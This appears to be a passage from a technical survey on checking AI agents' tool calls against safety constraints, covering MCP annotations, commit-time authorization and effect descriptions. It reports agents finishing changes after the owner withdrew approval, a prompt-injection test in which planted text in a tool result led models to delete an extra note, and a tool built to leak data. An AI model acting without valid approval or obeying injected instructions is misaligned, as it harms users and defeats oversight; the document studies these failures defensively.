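The recorded limits then always add up to at least what the provider has charged, even if some charges arrive weeks later. Pending charges no longer lower the safe limit from 1,095 to 995, because the 900 on record already includes them. This works only if the Airlock alone issues instructions and the provider never charges more than the limit. The operator can enforce the first condition by keeping the credentials in the Airlock, but must largely trust the provider to meet the second. If the provider tolerates small overruns, the Airlock can record the limit plus the tolerance.

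Showing adequacy is simple arithmetic for a budget, because a cap on the recorded limits also caps the charges. It is much harder for a whole task. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so the agent could satisfy every clause with a useless trip. One suggestion is to have a second AI system search for such outcomes and show them to the parties before they sign. This would help with oversights, but someone still has to recognise that an outcome is unwanted, and how well the search works is left to future evaluation.

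### Can a model of the world support a guarantee?

Researchers have argued about these premises on a much larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper, proposes that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These correspond to the effect descriptions, the safety constraint and the proof check used here. The world model can be incomplete, but it should include all the effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

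Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly get models and data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that one proposal would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

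In a reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe points out that the framework doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can instead limit the probability of harm. The correction is fair, but getting the data is still difficult. Showing that fewer than one in a million payments exceed the budget requires trustworthy figures for how often the payment service overcharges.

The argument continued in comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework. One commenter dismissed the idea that a model could be certain to include everything that might happen and still rule out enough to be useful. The payment limits are a small counterexample, as long as the provider honours them, because they overstate what the agent has spent yet leave most of the budget usable. Another commenter asked how a model could include every possible human reaction. A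 gate for tool calls doesn't solve that problem either. It can control who receives an email, but if the email must not manipulate its reader, a person has to judge the text.

The difficulty therefore depends on the constraint. Files, databases and ledgers follow rules that programmers wrote, so the objection about missing laws of nature is weaker for them. Checking that only the consulate receives the passport requires a record of recipients, but no theory of what officials do with passports. Checking is difficult when the constraint concerns what happens after the data leaves, such as a rule that no recipient may misuse it.

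The guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring the system while it runs can show that the model is wrong. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, although the commenter who dismissed useful models argued otherwise. For example, if the service charges a fee of 7, the gate should immediately stop using the old limit.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme backed by ARIA, a British research funding agency. It set out to show AI working in critical systems under mathematical guarantees, but has since changed direction. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would build specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

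Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the programme moved £18 million from training models to tools for modelling and verification. The original plan also sought international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely, and the programme focuses on making society more resilient. ARIA dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

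This brings the programme closer to work its critics support. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. But ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of its world models, so the change doesn't settle whether such models can work for physical systems. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. For a tool gate, the specifications and assumptions to audit are the three premises above.

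### Permission that runs out before the call takes effect

Permission is part of the state, and it can change while an agent works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay. An access token may still be valid after the task it was issued for has ended, and a call that was appropriate as the first step of a task may be inappropriate as the fiftieth. Asking for approval again before every step would catch these cases, but it can lead people to grant a broad "remember my approval". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, lists "checked once, trusted forever" among the recurring root causes of vulnerabilities. For example, the software may check a plug-in's signature at installation and never again.

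*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 5 of them, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it. For instance, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did, for example because the displayed command left out some of its arguments.

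Santos-Grueiro also tested how agents behave when permission changes during a task. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test environment withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In one version the agent received no signal, and in another it received a notice. The table shows how many runs finished the task with an unauthorised change when nothing at the service blocked it:

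| Model | No signal | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The numbers for Fable are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice that reached them in time. Giving them a tool to check the status was less reliable. GPT used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2, but Sonnet's fell only from 30 to 22. Even a model that always checks can check too early, because the owner may withdraw approval just afterwards.

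The remedy is to check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization. The service must find one complete justification for that exact change. The justification requires an approval that is still valid, conditions that have not changed, finished prerequisites, a request that matches what the owner approved, and a branch of the task that nobody has cancelled.

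The facts used to allow a call must all belong to the same justification. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner approves a change to that version but then withdraws the second approval. A service that checks separately for a live approval and an approval for the current version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8.

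In a test with two bug-fixing tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish code after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. A service that checked only the state of the code published all 12. One that also checked the approval, in the same transaction that updated the code repository, published none. In 11 of the blocked runs, the agent followed its instructions and published to a staging site for which it had separate approval, so blocking a call at the last moment didn't usually leave these agents stuck.

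Checking approval and making the change in one indivisible step is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that covers one exact change, works once and soon expires. The other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires. A shorter lifetime reduces the time in which this can happen, but more reservations expire unused. The extra checking added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

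Competition for the same record was more of a problem. When 16 workers tried to change one ticket at once, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version that the other workers' reservations didn't cover. Lean proofs support the central guarantees, but they assume that every protected change goes through the check and that the policy includes every relevant fact.

A call with a current approval can still be unsafe, since the owner may have approved something harmful. But a service could check the unsafe precondition in the same step that makes the change. The file system would confirm that no protected file is named `report.txt` as part of the move itself, so the build script couldn't create one between the check and the move. For this kind of arrangement, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires either that one trusted transaction both use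 up the permit and make the irreversible change, or that the recipient redeem the permit before applying the change in a way that is safe to repeat. An operator can often arrange this for its own database. A bank or an outside mail provider may offer neither option, and the gate then has to use a safety margin, like the 100 it set aside for pending charges.

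## What deployed tools declare about their effects

Every calculation so far uses a written description of an action's effects. Ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools provide a gate with much less information. In the current specification, a tool definition can contain a name, a title, icons, a plain-language description, schemas for the arguments and result, and annotations. It has no field for preconditions on the state, and the annotations are the only machine-readable part that concerns effects.

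### Schemas

Tool authors write the input schema in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the form that data must take. A schema can require an amount to be a number no greater than 500. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision lets authors use all of JSON Schema, so a schema can now also make the limits on one argument depend on another, for example by setting a lower maximum for instant transfers. But it still can't limit the total sent in a day, because that total isn't an argument of the call.

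The output schema describes a tool's result. A server that publishes one must return results that match it, which helps a gate keep accurate records. If a payment tool has to return an `amount_charged`, the gate can record the actual fee instead of assuming the worst case. But this information arrives after the call, and the schema specifies only that `amount_charged` is a number. A person still has to tell the gate to add this number to the day's spending.

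### Four hints

The annotations include four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the reference for the official Python library, defines them and their defaults. The last column below adds what a gate could infer from a hint known to be correct.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a gate could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool doesn't modify its environment | false | if true, the call can't break a constraint on that environment |
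| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds things | true | if false, the call can't remove anything the constraint protects |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | if true, an immediate repeat does no further harm |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with external entities, as a web search does | true | nothing about any particular fact |

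The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are pessimistic, so a client should assume that a tool with no annotations may destroy things, do more damage when repeated, and reach outside systems.

Writing the hints as relations between the state *s* before a call and the state *s′* after it shows how little regression can get out of them:

```
read-only:           s′ = s
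additive only:       s′ contains every fact in s
anything else:       s′ can be any state
```

In the last case, the call might break any constraint that can be broken, so it is unsafe in every state where it can run. A tool for moving files falls into this group because some moves overwrite a file and the hint covers the whole tool, so an honest author has to mark it destructive. The gate must then stop or escalate every move, even one to an unused name. A permission list that contains only tool names has the same effect.

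The middle case is more useful for some constraints than for others. A tool that only adds things can't erase a protected file's contents, but it can still exceed a spending cap or break a confidentiality rule, for example by sending an email that puts a copy of confidential information in someone's mailbox. The protocol also doesn't formally define "additive", so reading it as "every old fact stays true" assumes more than the protocol states.

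The read-only hint is the only one that lets a gate skip the check altogether. The gate must still check any constraint on what the agent has read, like the one the calendar example needed, because the hint covers only the tool's effects on its environment.

### Why clients may not rely on them

All of this assumed the hints are correct. The protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server could mark a tool read-only and then delete files with it. An honest author can also get a hint wrong, as happened with the plain-language description of `move_file`.

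The maintainers knew about this weakness from the beginning. According to a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

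The same post proposes a test for new annotations. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, the proposal is for a contract, and contracts belong in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. An effect description used for regression is a contract by this test, because a gate that relies on a false description will allow harmful calls. So the maintainers would probably not accept full effect descriptions as annotations, however well designed.

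Effect descriptions can also go in a tool definition's `_meta` field, which holds custom data. The post recommends this field for cases where one organisation runs both the server and the client, so a company could use it today to describe the effects of its internal tools. Other people's clients would ignore the descriptions, since they aren't built to read those keys.

### Proposals to extend the hints

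By March 2026, contributors to the Model Context Protocol had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. In April, the protocol's contributors chartered an interest group, led by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI, to consider such proposals together. The group's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four draft proposals for discussion. The group can only make recommendations. Its open questions include whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether tool results should also carry them.

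*SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub, comes closest to what a gate needs. A tool that can both read and delete files currently has to be marked destructive even when the agent only needs to read. Morrow proposes a method called `tools/resolve`. The client sends the arguments it plans to use, and the server returns annotations for that call. In principle, the server could also check its files before answering and report that a move to an unused name destroys nothing.

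That would give the gate roughly the same answer for one call that regression derives for all calls. But the gate would be relying on the server's answer without verifying it. That answer would also concern destruction in general, whereas the user's constraint may be about spending or one folder. And the answer could be out of date by the time the move runs.

SEP-1913, which Morrow wrote with Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would attach markings such as "sensitive" or "private" to results, and these would persist as the data moves through a session. In the calendar example, the markings would supply the missing fact that the agent has already read something private. They describe the state, so a gate would still need a description of each tool that could disclose the data.

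None of this has reached the specification. The July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions and moved long-running tasks into an extension, but its list of changes doesn't mention the four hints. Model Context Protocol releases now follow a six-month schedule, so the next opportunity to include any of this is probably early 2027.

### How many tools carry the hints

Two studies from the summer of 2026 counted hints in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, and got quite different results.

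Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the registry on 27 July 2026. It held 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,454 had no remote address and would have had to be installed before they could be queried. They asked each of the other 9,234 for its list of tools, without logging in or calling any tool. Nearly half failed to connect, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

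Of these tools, 74.0% set at least one hint and 61.7% set all four. Most of the tools that set hints come from a single publisher, whose 44,227 tools make up 45.0% of the total and always set all four. Without that publisher, the shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%. The most common combination, which marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, is evidently a template, since it covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% without that publisher.

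Authors set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but often on tools they also marked read-only, where the hint has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructive classification that applies, and 3.1% are declared destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher hardly changes these two figures (11.7% and 3.2%), so they are the most dependable in the census. For roughly seven in eight tools, a client cannot tell from this hint whether the tool destroys or only adds.

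In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew a random sample of 400 from 7,258 packages for servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 worked, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and 2 were no longer available. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

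| | Census | Census without the largest publisher | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of server | hosted remotely | hosted remotely | installed locally |
| Tools | 98,291 | 54,064 | 2,766 |
| Tools with no hints | 26.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |

Excluding the one publisher removes about two thirds of the gap. The rest could easily come from the difference between hosted servers and local packages, or from chance. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so a few large servers can shift the result substantially. The largest server had 300 tools, or 11% of all tools in the sample. The choice of servers also matters. When Afsar used the same method on 24 well-known servers, 16 started, and 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations.

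None of Afsar's 2,766 tools had a seriously malformed schema. Tool authors evidently fill in machine-readable fields when software depends on them, and an agent can hardly call a tool whose argument schema is broken. But little stops working when a hint is missing. If widely used gates refused tools without effect descriptions, authors would have a similar reason to write them.

Neither study tested whether the hints are true. That would require reading the code behind each tool or running it.

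### When a payment times out

Besides a description of what a call is supposed to change, the gate needs a way to check whether the change happened. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish what happened in the world from what the agent's software has observed. For example, a payment either went through or it didn't, but the software may have to record its outcome as unknown.

In the earlier example of a payment of 120 that timed out, the supplier's total for the day was either 300 or 420. The agent's software has four ways to finish the job. If it sends the payment again, the supplier may be paid twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may be asking for money it never sent. If it abandons the task without requesting a refund, the supplier may keep the payment for a cancelled order. The software can also wait, but that leaves the task unfinished.

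In the newest revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), *Streamable HTTP* requires a server to treat a closed connection as a cancellation and to send nothing more about that request. The server should stop working on it "as soon as practical", but it may already have made a payment by then. Earlier revisions let a client reconnect and get the response it missed. Now a client that still wants the result has to send a new request with a new identifier, so the server can't use that identifier to recognise the repeat.

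The tool itself can help by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts at an operation, so that the service carries out the payment only once. With a key, the retry in the example leaves the total at 420, under the cap of 500, so a gate can allow it. A status query also works, because it lets the gate check whether the total is 300 or 420 before allowing or blocking the retry. The idempotent hint can't replace either one, because an ordinary payment tool isn't idempotent. If the tool does accept a key, it can show this only in its argument schema, so each client has to check tool by tool. The tasks extension gives the client a handle for checking progress, but the connection can break before the handle arrives.

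The first three failures in the table below come from such unknown outcomes. Trofimov and Novikov list eight failures and derive what a tool, or the service behind it, would have to expose for software to rule out each one.

| Failure | Example | What would have to be available |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | a retry pays an invoice twice | a way to recognise a repeated operation |
| Missing effect | an order goes ahead without its payment | a reliable record of the outcome; for several tools at once, a joint commit |
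| Orphaned compensation | a refund reverses a payment that never happened | the outcome, before any refund |
| Residue | a non-refundable flight outlasts a cancelled trip | staging, or an undo that really works |
| Premature effect | an offer letter goes out before the manager refuses approval | a quote, a dry run or a hold that expires |
| Contaminated effect | invitations name a room that another branch of the task has given up | stable identifiers, to track which effects depend on which |
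| Conflicting effects | two agents publish incompatible edits to one file | the shared resource, and which operations can safely happen in either order |
| Phantom compensation | a supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | control over who sees an effect, and when |

The four hints cover part of the first row and none of the other seven. Some agent software, such as Atomix, makes up for this with its own declarations about each tool, but these are used only within that software.

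Some problems on this list would remain even with a better interface. Once an outside supplier has read an offer and ordered materials, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo that order. If a task involves irreversible actions through two separate tools, a crash between the actions leaves only the first one done, unless both tools can prepare an action first and commit it later.

The catalog also serves a different purpose from regression. It concerns whether a task's surviving effects are consistent with each other, and Trofimov and Novikov exclude security and policy violations from it. Even if a move tool had an idempotency key, a status query and a working undo, a gate could not infer from them that the tool overwrites existing files. The catalog does provide the means to keep the gate's record of the state accurate.

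### Asking a person instead

When the hints and schemas don't show whether a call is safe, the usual fallback is human approval. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't require any particular part of the system to ask for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examines how often any part does ask.

The host, the application that runs the model, can prompt the user before it forwards a call. The server can instead send the user a question through the host, using a feature called elicitation. This works only if the host supports elicitation, and the specification doesn't settle what a server should do if the host doesn't.

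Yao and colleagues took 1,000 code repositories from the registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if any call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models classified a sample of the tools by reading the code, and human annotators checked 60 of them. An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation on the server side. Among the 168 tools that used elicitation by default, 130 would run even if the host couldn't pass the question to the user. Of these, 100 fell back on a confirmation argument that the model can set itself.

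They traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. Only 7 asked for approval before ordinary tool calls, and 32 had no approval step. In 39 of the 41, a server's hint that a tool is destructive changed nothing, even if it was accurate, because the host either asked anyway or never asked.

They then paired each of 269 sampled destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications, the call would run without any enforced human approval, and across all 41 hosts the figure was 74.9%. The result depends heavily on which applications are included. Adding seven closed-source ones, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the applications' figure to 47.5%. These percentages count tool-host pairs rather than actual calls, and users can change the defaults.

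Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen under different defaults:

| Default | Destructive pairs without approval | Harmless pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host supports elicitation | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is annotated as safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |

Prompting by default nearly closes the gap, but users would also have to approve most of the tools in the last column, which looked destructive to a simple program and turned out not to be. As Doshi and colleagues warned, people who see too many requests get used to approving them. A derived unsafe precondition would help most here. A gate with an effect description for file moves would prompt the user only when the destination holds a protected file, while a host that relies on the hints has to prompt for every move or none.

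The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose authors declared them read-only or non-destructive. Including destructive tools that the program had overlooked raises the share to at least 10.6% across all hosts. Some of these declarations are presumably mistakes, but others may reflect different definitions of "destructive". Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive, but an author could fairly call an email tool non-destructive under MCP's definition, because sending only adds a message.

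Having every server refuse when it can't reach a person would also prevent destructive calls from running unapproved. But 71.0% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal, including cases where the host had already asked the user and the server had no access to the answer. Yao and colleagues suggest a way for hosts to declare that they obtain approval.

The missing approvals matter more when someone is trying to misuse the agent. In a live test with four of the software kits, the user asked the agent to delete one note, and a tool result contained planted text telling it to delete another. One of the five inexpensive models tested never complied, but the other four deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs. Confirmation arguments gave little protection. Where the planted text didn't mention the argument, the models still supplied it in 127 of the 169 runs in which they tried to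 delete the second note.

### Training models on effect types

A further possibility is to give the declarations to the model and train it to act on them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld for this purpose. It has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. Each tool declares one of four effect types:

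- **Pure** tools compute a result from their arguments alone.
- **Read** tools look at the state.
- **Write** tools make changes that someone can correct later.
- **Destructive** tools make changes that nobody can take back. Sending an email belongs here, because the recipients will have read it.

Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent and which resources it reads and writes. For example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, and `find_events` reads `event:*`. This is the footprint described earlier, and it takes one line per tool.

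A program can use these declarations to check an agent's trace without human judges. It checks that the agent gets the user's confirmation before a destructive call, doesn't repeat a write that isn't idempotent, and reads a resource before changing it. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on correct traces. Before training, the model completed 53% of office tasks and made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks. After training, it completed 99%, and one trained version broke none of the rules.

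The caution didn't carry over well to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych also tested the models in an online shop with 17 tools that never appeared in training, where the destructive actions are paying, cancelling and refunding. The table shows results for 547 tasks:

| Version of the model | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 82.6% | 24 |
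| Same, with effect types in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same as the second row, plus examples of declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |

Training improved the model's shopping but made it worse at asking for confirmation before acting. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls rising from 1, 2 and 2 to 45, 6 and 39. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the trained model never seeing the effect types, so that it learned to ask before calls with particular names. They then wrote the types into the tool descriptions and gave some office tools different names during training. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

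These models have at most about four billion parameters, and much larger ones may generalise better. But the program that counted the violations needed only the declarations and the trace, and it worked on both the shop's and the office's tools. A gate could apply the same three rules before each call and block all those unconfirmed purchases, whatever the model had learned.

EffectWorld's declarations are also the only ones in this section that would be of much use for regression. As with any footprint, a gate can skip checking a constraint that concerns only resources outside the write patterns. Kovalenko and Redchych used the footprints in a similar way, in a program that removed, merged and reordered calls in deliberately wasteful traces. The program accepted a change only if a replay reached the same final state, and it cut the average number of calls per trace from 4.52 to the optimal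 2.11.

However, the declarations don't specify the new values of resources that match the write patterns, and they don't include conditional effects. Each tool has one effect type for all its calls, so a file move would be labelled destructive whether or not anything was at the destination. MCP's hints contain even less information, since they don't name the resources. A gate can use these declarations and hints to select which calls to examine, if the publisher is trusted, but it can't derive from them the states in which a particular call is unsafe. That requires a fuller description, taken from the tool's code, documentation or observed behaviour.

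## Where fuller descriptions of tools come from

People can write fuller descriptions by hand, programs can extract them from a tool's code, and language models can draft them from its documentation. Regression requires a description that covers a call's effects as well as its output. When an agent buys a book, the output is the receipt and the effect is the charge to the card. A gate that enforces a spending cap has to predict the charge, so a contract that covers only the receipt is not enough.

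### Descriptions written by hand

By the early 1990s, researchers were writing effect descriptions for everyday software. At the University of Washington, Etzioni, Weld and colleagues built softbots (software robots) that worked in a Unix shell. They described commands such as `ls` and `mv` as planning actions with preconditions and effects, so that a planner could combine them to reach a user's goal. Their notation separated changes to the world from changes to the agent's information. For example, `mv` alters the file system, while `ls` only gives the agent information. A softbot could also record that its information about a place was complete. After listing every file in a directory, it could infer that a name missing from the list was free, which a gate has to check before it allows a move. These descriptions took a lot of work to write because a single Unix command can have dozens of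 options.

OWL-S, a language its designers submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, was meant to let programs find and combine web services without a programmer's help. A provider could state a service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects in a formal vocabulary. For example, a bookseller could list the receipt as an output and the charge to the card as an effect.

OWL-S never came into wide use, probably because the people who did the work weren't the ones who benefited. A provider had to learn a logic-based language and share a vocabulary with its clients, but gained little until many clients could read the result. Programmers who wanted to connect to a service could read its documentation instead. Agents now choose tools with no programmer present, so the case for machine-readable effects is stronger than it was in 2004. But the sparse hints on MCP tools suggest that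 the incentives haven't changed much.

A more limited description takes far less work. Atomix (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) is software that groups an agent's tool calls and makes their effects final together. Each tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code that names the resources a call reads and may change, and classifies the effect by whether Atomix can delay or undo it. The adapter also supplies a key for recognising repeated calls and, where possible, a way to undo a call's effect. For example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole group is ready. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

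The 20 adapters in the prototype contain 331 lines of these descriptions, about 17 per tool. An adapter gives roughly the same information as EffectWorld's declarations, a footprint and an effect class, and also leaves out conditional effects. For some tools, even the footprint is vague. For example, an adapter for controlling a desktop by mouse can name only an area of the interface, not what a click there will delete.

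Mohammadi and colleagues also put deliberate mistakes into the adapters and counted the resulting invariant violations. An invariant violation here is a result that the task's consistency rules forbid, such as an order that one agent cancels while another changes its address.

| Mistake in the adapter | Invariant violations in 200 trials | Irreversible effects leaked in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
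| None | 0 | 0 |
| Names too many resources | 0 | 0 |
| Names too few resources | 66 | 0 |
| Wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| No way to undo the call | 0 | 35 |

Naming too many resources was the only harmless mistake, since it just makes agents wait for each other unnecessarily. A wrong effect class can do more harm than the table shows. In another test, the agent tried to send 500 emails that should never have gone out. Atomix stopped all of them when the adapter classified email as irreversible, but 300 got through when it didn't.

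Two names for the same resource cause similar trouble. An adapter that compares names as plain text will treat `report.txt` and `./report.txt` as different files. In 28 cases where two calls should have conflicted, comparing plain text missed 12 conflicts, while converting the names to a standard form first missed none. Treating everything as one resource also missed none but produced 28 false conflicts.

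An action can be unacceptable even when its adapters are correct. In one test, Atomix let through all 22 invalid changes, then blocked all 22 once the researchers added a check that runs just before effects become final. Checking a derived unsafe precondition at the same point would stop a harmful email. But Atomix makes reservations immediately, so the check would come too late to prevent the call and could only trigger a cancellation.

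### Descriptions extracted from code

A tool's code determines many of its effects, even when its documentation is wrong. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that extracts effects from tools written in the Rust programming language. It uses static analysis, which considers every path a program could take, without running it. People first label the library functions that interact with anything outside the program, such as those that write files or send data over a network. The analysis then starts where a call enters the tool, follows the data through the code and lists the labelled functions it can reach.

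The output, which they call a synopsis, is short. One tool's description mentions only that it writes `content` to the file at `path`. Its synopsis is:

```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The last line shows that the tool also sends data derived from the content over the network. It sends usage statistics, including the length of what it wrote, to an outside service. Adam and colleagues planted this behaviour to imitate a recent data leak in the agent OpenClaw. The synopsis would give a company with confidential code enough reason to refuse the tool, while a model that trusted the description would have used it.

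The analysis over-reports because it must cover every possible argument. The file path isn't known until the tool is called, so this synopsis covers writes to any file. It also doesn't distinguish sending the length of the content from sending the content itself. A tool that runs shell commands could do almost anything, and one that contacts a social media site might read or publish a post.

To narrow this down, Adam and colleagues have tool developers wrap each risky operation in its own small sandbox, which receives a policy with every call. When the tool is about to write a file, the path is known, so the sandbox can refuse the write. Static analysis also verifies that the tool never bypasses the sandbox or alters the policy.

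They compared four arrangements on three tasks, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In the first task, the agent had to save an access key in the project folder, and in the harmful version it guessed the wrong folder. The second task involved the tool with the hidden statistics. In the third, the agent published a project on GitHub, and in the harmful version the project included a configuration file with a secret key.

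| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six replayed sessions are too few to estimate error rates, and the researchers supplied the right policy for each call. The approach also creates a lot of work for tool developers, who have to change their code. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the client needs special hardware or a similar mechanism to confirm that the server is running the analyzed code.

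Missed effects are harder to assess, and Adam and colleagues didn't measure them. An analysis can miss an effect if a tool reaches the operating system through a function that nobody labelled. Adam and colleagues recommend that an analyser reject such low-level operations or treat them as very broad effects. The analysis also can't detect what happens outside the tool's own code. For example, it can detect that a tool sends a deletion to a database, but not that the database's CASCADE setting will remove a hundred other rows. Most agent tools are not written in Rust. The same techniques apply to Python and JavaScript, but they are much harder to make reliable, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in those languages.

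A synopsis gives the kind of effect but not the resulting state. For example, `fs:write` doesn't distinguish creating a file from replacing one. Richer labels could in principle fix this. MCP's `move_file` tool calls the standard function `fs.rename`, so one careful description of that function, including the case where it overwrites a file, would apply to every tool that uses it. Popular libraries contain far fewer such functions than there are tools, and the functions' behaviour changes slowly, so this seems to be where people could write full effect descriptions by hand with the least work.

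For shell commands, an alternative is to run the command and record what changes. The prototype runs them in a system called `try`, which keeps all file changes temporary until it has checked them. Running a command similarly on many small test folders and generalising from the changes is a form of specification mining. This method tends to miss effects, the opposite of static analysis's usual error, because it can report only effects that occurred during a test. For example, if no test includes an existing file at the destination, `mv` will appear only to rename files, not to overwrite them.

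### Descriptions drafted by language models

Language models can write PDDL the way they write other code. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) gave a model a plain-language description of a planning problem and the names of the available actions. The model had to supply the predicates, preconditions and effects itself. It worked as an agent for up to 50 steps and could edit the files, check their syntax and run a planner. It could also use a second model to check whether the resulting plan made sense. The second model was given the plan but not the PDDL.

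The test set contains 106 problems from four domains. To score a description, Laule and colleagues ran the resulting plan in a simulator the model had never had access to. A plan passed if every action could run and the final state met the goal.

| Model | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31b | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
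| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35b | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The best model succeeded on 89.6% of the problems. When the same model wrote plans directly, with no PDDL, it reached 74.5%. These are open-weight models, and stronger ones would probably do better. For a gate, the column to worry about is "Plan failed". Invalid PDDL is harmless because a program rejects it at once, but most of the failed plans came from descriptions that looked fine and were wrong about the world. (A few may have failed because a model mistranslated a correct plan for the simulator.)

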